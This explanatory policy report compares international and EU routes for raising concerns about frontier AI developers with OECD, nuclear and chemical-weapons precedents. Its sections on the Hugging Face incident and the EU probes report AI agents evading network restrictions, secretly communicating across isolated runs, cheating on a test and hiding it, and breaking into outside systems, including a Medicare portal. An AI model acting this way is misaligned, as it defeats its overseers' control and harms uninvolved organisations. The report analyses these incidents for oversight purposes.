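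NCPs have received more than 650 complaints since 2000. Estimates of how often they help depend on which cases and outcomes are counted. The OECD reported in 2016 that about half of the cases NCPs had accepted since 2011 ended in an agreement. In 2015, campaign groups reviewed 250 complaints by communities and organisations, including those that NCPs rejected, and found that 14% had led to some form of remedy and only 1% had directly improved conditions for the victims.

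### The spyware complaint against Gamma

A complaint about surveillance software shows how the procedure works when a technology company is secretive. In February 2013 Privacy International and four other groups complained to the British NCP about Gamma International UK, which marketed FinFisher, a program that secretly takes over a person's computer or phone. The groups alleged that Bahrain's government had used FinFisher against activists and that Gamma had not done enough to prevent such abuse.

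The NCP accepted part of the complaint that June. The parties did not reach an agreement, so the NCP examined the case itself. Gamma would not identify its customers, and the NCP could not establish that the company had supplied the software to Bahrain. It did not uphold the allegation that Gamma had contributed to the harm described.

The groups were more successful with their complaint about Gamma's general conduct. In its final statement in February 2015, the NCP found that the company had no adequate human rights policy and had not carried out the checks the Guidelines require. It also criticised Gamma for obstructing the complaint. The NCP recommended changes, but a follow-up a year later found no evidence that the company had made them.

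The German NCP received a parallel complaint about Trovicor, a surveillance company in Munich. It rejected most of the complaint for lack of evidence and took up only the company's general approach to managing risk.

Someone who complained about a frontier AI developer would face similar difficulties. The company would hold the records of what its model did and could refuse to share them, citing commercial secrecy or security. It would be easier to prove that the company lacked proper safeguards than that a particular model caused a particular harm. In a complaint about the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI's public admissions would provide some of the evidence that the groups in the Gamma case lacked.

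### New OECD rules on technology and AI

When the groups complained about Gamma, they had to rely on the Guidelines' general rules on human rights, because the chapter on science and technology mostly encouraged companies to share know-how with the countries where they operated. In 2023, governments revised the Guidelines to expect companies to look for and address harm from the technology they develop, sell or use. The Guidelines also cover potential harm, so an NCP could consider a complaint about a dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

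In 2026 the OECD published guidance on what this means for AI. It covers suppliers of money, hardware and data, companies that develop or deploy AI, and businesses that use it. For each it applies the OECD's six steps of due diligence, the process by which a company looks for harm it may cause and deals with it:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
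3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Check whether the measures work.
5. Tell the public what the company has done.
6. Help to put harm right where appropriate.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, recommends citing the guidance in complaints but is disappointed that it does not list the many kinds of harm AI can cause. A complainant would therefore have to argue from the guidance's general steps. In the Medicare case, they could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the danger of letting an internal model use the open internet (the second step), why nobody noticed the intrusion for two months (the fourth), and why Australia did not receive an email until a month after that (the fifth).

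Campaigners have considered using this route against frontier developers. An undated project proposal for the campaign group PauseAI, *Advocacy to OECD to slow down AGI developers*, sought AI safety experts to help prepare complaints. It suggested that the companies' answers might reveal material for lawsuits or press coverage. An NCP would question the companies, not the OECD itself as the proposal describes, and the companies could decline to answer.

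The proposal was modelled on an earlier complaint about a BP-led oil pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey. Campaigners filed that complaint in 2003, and the British NCP did not issue its last statement until 2011. This is a discouraging precedent, because AI developers would replace the models in question many times in that time.

It is unclear whether anyone has filed a complaint over the dangers of frontier AI. Ten complaints that OECD Watch lists under the Guidelines' opening chapter concern companies such as Glencore, Barrick Gold and Maersk. None concerns an AI developer, but ten is too small a share of all complaints to show whether one has been filed.

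### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups.

The Panel's job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one report a year that is useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Panel can also publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses.

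In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. People in those countries might have good reason to raise concerns with the Panel, but the resolution gives them no procedure for doing so. It only allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally. Anyone can write to the Panel's published contact address, but the Panel has no duty to reply, assess the evidence or explain why it left something out.

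The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a more formal process. People who declare relevant expertise can comment on its drafts, and its authors must record how they dealt with each comment. A similar rule would let AI researchers get a documented answer, but not an investigation.

The AI Panel has to hear states' views, and its co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to do so and to report on their work. Australia could raise the Medicare incident there, but it could not insist that the Panel study the incident. This limit protects the Panel's independence, since a government could otherwise use the Panel to pursue a rival country's companies.

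Some researchers doubt that this independence is secure. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the Panel's first report named donors but not amounts, and did not declare individual members' interests. They also asked whether states could filter the Panel's findings. The Panel's press release of 21 September 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, partly answers this question by stating that the findings do not need UN approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

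### The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

That press release introduced the Panel's first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to be separate. They also tried to cheat on a test and hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX.

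Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack on 16 July. It had reported the attack to police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. Until then, Hugging Face could have described the attack to an international body but could not have named the developer.

The Panel found that the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous: an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it to do so. The Panel also found that basic security had failed, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping these agents was no guarantee that people could control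 more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a serious loss of control was.

The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research, rather than on the Panel's own investigation of the incident. METR's work makes the evidence stronger than a company's word alone, but the Panel still depended on others for access. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had turned to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks.

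The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure can spread across borders. A state could quote this in a letter to the Security Council to argue that an incident at a company deserves the Council's attention. The brief makes no recommendations, but it describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that decision-makers could adapt.

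### Is the Panel an early warning system?

Secretary-General Guterres said in September 2025 that the Panel would be "the world's early warning system and evidence engine", according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. "Evidence engine" fits the Panel better than "early warning system". It published its brief two months after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in. That is quick for a scientific assessment by 40 people, but the attack was already public and over.

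The Panel could miss incidents like the Medicare intrusion. When it published its brief on other misconduct by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI had known about the intrusion for weeks, but Albanese made it public only two days after the brief. OpenAI had no duty to tell the Panel, and the Panel had no power to ask for its records. An employee who knew about the intrusion could have written to the Panel, but the resolution has no procedure for receiving such a warning or protecting the person who sent it.

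Even a well-informed Panel could do little more than publish another brief or raise the matter with the General Assembly. It cannot open a case against a developer or order a model's suspension. The European Union's separate scientific panel, by contrast, can send a formal alert to a regulator. The UN Panel observed in its brief that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for a body that collects reports from many of them, but the Panel has no mandate to do this systematically.

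Companies and campaign groups can take part in the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days a year, but its purpose is to discuss cooperation and share experience. The co-chairs write a summary, and nobody has to respond to a particular concern. Guterres has encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, but this is only an invitation. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue in the session opening in September 2027, when states could ask for a formal way to submit evidence and a duty to respond to it.

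## How can outsiders trigger action under the EU AI Act?

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, can demand records from a frontier AI developer, test its models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine the company. If a concern is about an AI model itself, only a panel of scientists, companies that build on the model and people who work with its developer can formally raise it with the Commission. None of them can force the Commission to act.

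### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI sells its models in Europe and has its own duties under the Act, so a complainant does not have to show that the United States did anything wrong.

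All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

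These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It enforces them through its AI Office. Models on the market before the duties began are exempt from enforcement until August 2027, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. That delay matters less for frontier developers because they often replace their leading models.

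The right to complain under the Act is much wider for AI systems than for models. Systems are the products that companies build on models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Only the Commission enforces the rules for models, while national authorities supervise most systems. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model.

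### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The members listed in the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include one Australian and Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the EU panel.

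Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level; or
- a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

An alert about systemic risk can lead the Commission to apply the stricter duties to a model it has overlooked. An alert about a concrete risk is more useful to someone worried about future harm, because the panel does not have to show that the model has hurt anyone or that its developer has broken a rule. The panel could have acted on a warning in June that OpenAI was running an unsafe agent on the open internet, but it would still have had to explain what the concrete risk was and why it extended to Europe.

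The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. It may also include information the panel has gathered itself.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, but a majority of the whole panel must approve it (31 votes when all 60 seats are filled). The regulation sets this threshold because of an alert's possible consequences for the company. It provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may not be paid for the work.

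The panel may also struggle to get evidence, because it cannot question a company directly. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to request documents from the company. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It shows any documents it obtains only to the member leading the task and the members appointed to help. Most of the panel might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence.

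Once the panel has sent a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and panel members then advise on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, though it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents.

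### Complaints by companies, citizens and insiders

The AI Office also runs three channels for people and companies outside the panel, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

| Channel | Who may use it | What they may report | Can they stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint, Article 89 | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | Breaches of the duties on models | No |
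| General complaint, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and breaches of the Act, including those involving models | Yes |

Companies that build on a model have the strongest right to complain about it. They must identify the rule they think the provider has broken and give reasons. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission promises to examine the information, but it does not have to open proceedings. If a complaint leads it to open proceedings, it must hear the complainant before closing them.

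Companies may be reluctant to use this right. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a complainant would be accusing a supplier it depends on, and that the supplier could gain access to the file. A victim of an AI agent can complain through this channel only if it also builds on the developer's models, so Hugging Face could not have used it merely because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems.

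Article 85 allows any person or organisation to complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and its wording does not exclude people outside the EU. The authority must take the complaint into account. If the AI Office supervises the system, the complaint goes there instead, and the AI Office can investigate in response.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A campaign group could use the tool to report that ChatGPT had failed to tell users they were talking to an AI, but not to report that OpenAI had failed to assess the dangers of the model behind ChatGPT, which matters more for frontier safety.

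National authorities have a stronger right to an answer than the people who complain to them. An authority with good reason to suspect a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to assess it. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. An outsider will therefore achieve more by persuading a national authority to make such a request than by filing a complaint alone. However, this procedure also covers only systems.

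The whistleblower tool covers models. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that the AI Office launched it in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others. They can anonymously send documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act. An OpenAI employee worried about the company's agents in June 2026 could have used the tool. On its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the European Commission promises confidentiality and updates on a report's progress, but not an investigation.

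### Who has no formal route

Governments outside the EU, campaign groups and independent researchers have no formal way to complain about a model. They can write to the AI Office, but it does not have to reply. An official told Soares that the Office would monitor concerns from national regulators and EU citizens (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). This suggests the Office is willing to listen, but it does not give anyone a right to a decision.

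Complaining to the developer is a weak alternative. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form takes copyright complaints and requests for model documentation. It directs people with a security problem to the company's vulnerability reporting procedure, and it does not mention complaints about OpenAI's assessment of a model's risks.

The scientific panel is probably the best option for outsiders. Because its members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, a researcher with good evidence needs to interest only one or two of them to get started. If three members want a hearing with outside groups, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a campaign group could at least get its concern on the record.

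Australia could send the panel its records of the Medicare portal intrusion in the same way. The Australian member could not represent the government, because panel members may not take instructions from anyone, but she could read the evidence like her colleagues.

Going through the panel also helps protect sources who are afraid of the developer. A company under investigation can see much of the Commission's file but has no right to the panel's internal documents or correspondence. This protection is incomplete because the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

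Outsiders could also work through someone who has a formal right to raise concerns, if that party is willing to antagonize a powerful company. A campaign group might give its evidence to a company that builds on the model, which could then complain. A non-EU government might ask a friendly member state to raise the matter at the AI Board.

### From a question to a fine

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, calls technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

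If they are not, Article 91 lets the Commission send the company a binding request for documents and information. The Commission can fine the company for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer. Australia lacked this power in the Medicare case.

Under Article 92 the Commission can then test the model itself, either because the documents are insufficient or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers it runs on. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logging, so the company cannot see what the testers are doing. Members of the scientific panel can carry out the tests.

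Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that testing has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. Article 94 gives companies procedural rights, which normally include a chance to respond before a decision.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

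This could take many months, but the Commission also has an emergency procedure that is faster than most international ones. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers have geographical limits. AI Office staff can enter a company's premises when they investigate an AI system, but only within the EU, and Articles 91 to 94 give them no similar power for models. To get logs held in California, the Commission has to rely on requests and the threat of a fine. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop the developer from running it internally in the United States, which is how the Medicare intrusion happened.

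The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. An understaffed office has good reason to welcome evidence from outsiders, but it also has reason to close difficult cases.

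### The first requests and the planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reported in October that the August recipients included Chinese companies. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

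Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The incidents, which involved AI agents, included the Hugging Face break-in and others disclosed by Anthropic, whose Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

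The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

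No qualified alert is publicly known. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the special meeting but no alert. An unpublished alert could still exist, because the rules on what the panel must publish do not mention alerts. Members may also have had little reason to seek 31 votes for a formal warning, since Virkkunen had already asked for the panel's advice and the AI Office reportedly followed it. An alert would matter more if the Commission were reluctant to act.

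### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The Commission's case against the two companies may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover incidents during internal tests, according to Punto Informatico.

Punto Informatico also quoted a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This reading is practical, since an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not it is on sale, but the Act's text gives it little support. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others for the first time, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone.

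Bloomberg's sources described a different argument, that the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may come from a model's development, sale and use. The companies could reply that this duty applies only to models they have placed on the market. That reply would be weaker if a test used a model already on sale, since the exemption covers only work done before a model's release.

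The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether an experiment with an internal model would count as such testing, even if the model runs as an agent on the open internet, because the Act defines the term by reference to AI systems and their intended purpose.

The Medicare intrusion would be a harder case for the Commission than the Hugging Face break-in, because it involved an internal model and an Australian government website and had no obvious effect on the EU market. Australia would do better to present the intrusion as evidence that OpenAI's methods for assessing risk were inadequate, including for the models it sells in Europe. The Commission could then ask OpenAI about those methods without first deciding whether the intrusion fell under the Act.

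## How have states triggered inspections in nuclear and chemical arms control?

Inspectors under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties can visit sites in most of the world, and one state's suspicion can be enough to start the process. In the nuclear system, a state gives its information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which decides what to do with it. In the chemical system, a state can itself demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless other states vote within 12 hours to stop it. States have used the nuclear route several times, with mixed results, but none has demanded a chemical inspection of this kind.

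### How the IAEA handles outside information

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its material and sites, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

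The IAEA's founding statute asks member states to share information that might help the agency. The agency's staff also study satellite images, trade data and news reports, so a tip can come from anyone. But a tip does not open a formal case, and the agency does not have to inspect or tell the informant what it did. It checks tips against its own findings, and some are false. In 2003 it found that documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

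If doubts remain, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond its routine visits and can cover additional records or places. The safeguards agreement with North Korea, which follows the standard model, sets out the procedure:

1. The agency concludes that it cannot do its job with the information it has, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections.
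2. It consults the state and asks for more access.
3. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.
4. If the state still refuses, the Board can find it in non-compliance and report it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Board decides these matters by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The statute requires it to report any non-compliance it finds but sets no deadline, and the Board has sometimes waited months or longer.

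After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament. A dispute with North Korea tested that authority a year later.

### North Korea and the satellite pictures

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. By July 1992, inspectors had found that their sample results did not fit this account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the declared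 plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match. There should have been more of both, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September 1992, when their hosts told them it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, pictures from that autumn showed the ground being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

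North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency using information from a third party. The agency replied that its own analysis had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore evidence of where the missing waste might be.

A body that received a similar tip about a frontier AI developer today could not give that reply. The pictures were persuasive because the agency already had a declaration and laboratory results to compare them with. No international body collects declarations from AI developers. If Australia had sent an international body its server records from the Medicare portal incident, that body could have compared them with little except OpenAI's own statements.

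Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. Later that month agency staff showed the pictures to the Board in a closed session, and the Board called for access without taking a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The Independent reported that China and Libya voted against.

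The agency made its referral less than eight weeks after formally requesting an inspection, but it never got the inspection. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. Its resolution did not mention sanctions, which China opposed, according to The Independent. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty after talks with the United States, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

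### An exile group's disclosure about Iran

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran at a press conference in Washington. One was a plant at Natanz for enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. The group had no standing at the IAEA, but it did not need any to draw attention to the sites. Western intelligence services may already have known about Natanz, but the publicity made it harder to ignore. IAEA inspectors visited the plant in February 2003.

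The inspectors later found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years. The Board nevertheless waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Much of the delay was political, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had suspended enrichment during the talks.

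Iran's referral had more effect than North Korea's. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) counts six Security Council resolutions that required Iran to act, several of which imposed sanctions. An organisation with no formal right to complain had helped start a process that ended in binding measures. But three and a half years passed between the press conference and the referral.

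### Syria and the missing evidence

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA information that the building had been an almost finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, criticised the United States for the delay and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could check it.

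By then Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. It allowed one visit in June 2008, and the samples inspectors took contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely, and refused further access. The agency could have requested a special inspection but never did.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building in Syria was very likely a reactor. On 9 June its Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Council discussed the matter in private that July and took no action. Inspectors got wider access only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

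The states that held the information chose when to share it, and by the time they did, much of the physical evidence was gone. A developer could delete records of an AI agent's actions far faster than Syria removed a reactor. A useful right of referral for frontier AI would therefore need a way to order a developer to preserve its records before anyone has decided whether the complaint is justified.

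### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA later investigated uranium traces that its inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran. Outside information also played a part in this case, since Israel had publicly identified one of the sites in 2018. On 12 June 2025 (the date given in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with the investigation.

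Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iranian officials have accused the agency of providing justification for the attack, according to Ynet News' *IAEA chief urges Iran to 'seriously improve' cooperation to ease tensions*. The vote did not necessarily cause the attack, as Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November. Still, an agency cannot control how governments use its findings, and a state has less reason to cooperate if it fears they will be used to justify attacking it.

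The attack also stopped most inspections. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote came fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

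The Security Council took up the referral on 27 October. Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda, but they could not veto a procedural decision, and the motion passed 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, Anews reported. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council he could not confirm that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran's president has said the country will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association expects no Council action because Russia and China can veto it.

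### Asking for clarification about chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, possessing and using chemical weapons. It had 193 member states in December 2025, including the United States and China, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the convention's inspections.

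Only states can make a complaint under the convention, but the complaint may concern a private company's site. Each member has agreed to admit inspectors to any location on its territory, and it needs domestic law to make companies comply. *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the US rules. A similar treaty on AI could let Australia ask for an inspection at OpenAI without first showing that the US government was responsible for what the agent did. However, Congress gave the president power to refuse a chemical inspection that might threaten national security.

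The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages a state that doubts another's compliance to start by asking that state directly for clarification. The other state must reply within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt.

A state can also send its question through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The Council must forward the question within 24 hours, and the state being questioned again has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the asking state can request more information, and the Council may have experts review the available information and report on it. The asking state can then request a special session of the Council. If its doubts are not resolved within 60 days, it can also request a special session of all the member states. Both sessions can only recommend measures.

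A similar right for AI incidents would have let Australia demand details within 10 days of OpenAI's email, but it would not have made the email arrive sooner.

### The questions about Navalny

In August 2020 someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, in Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed, and OPCW tests confirmed the result. On 5 October 2021, Britain and 44 other states sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning under Article IX.

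Russia replied two days later, well within the time limit. It denied responsibility and asked Britain, France, Germany and Sweden questions of its own. The states that had asked first did not think Russia had answered their questions. Both sides could say they had used the procedure properly, but they learned little from the exchange.

Russia had earlier invited OPCW experts to visit. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, said in November 2021 that the visit had not happened because Russia had set stricter conditions than other countries do, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*. In October 2026 Britain was still accusing Russia of the poisoning, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

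The exchange put Russia's answer on record, which a public letter from 45 governments would not have guaranteed. The convention sets a deadline for the reply but gives no one the power to compel a truthful one. A state dissatisfied with the reply has to decide whether to demand an inspection.

### How a challenge inspection works

A state may request a challenge inspection at any time, without asking for clarification first. The request goes to the Executive Council and to the OPCW's director-general. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the treaty, it must contain:

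- the state to be inspected, and the host state if that is a different country;
- the point at which the inspectors will enter the country;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected breach, the treaty provisions concerned and the information behind the suspicion;
- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send.

The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, which leaves less time to hide evidence. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

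The treaty sets a limit for almost every later step. These are the main ones for a site that the inspected state has never declared:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour |
| Director-general notifies the inspected state | At least 12 hours before the team arrives |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
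| Inspected state takes the team to the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| Inspected state gives access inside the site | 108 hours after arrival |
| Team carries out the inspection | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after its return |
| Inspected state receives a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
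| Team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

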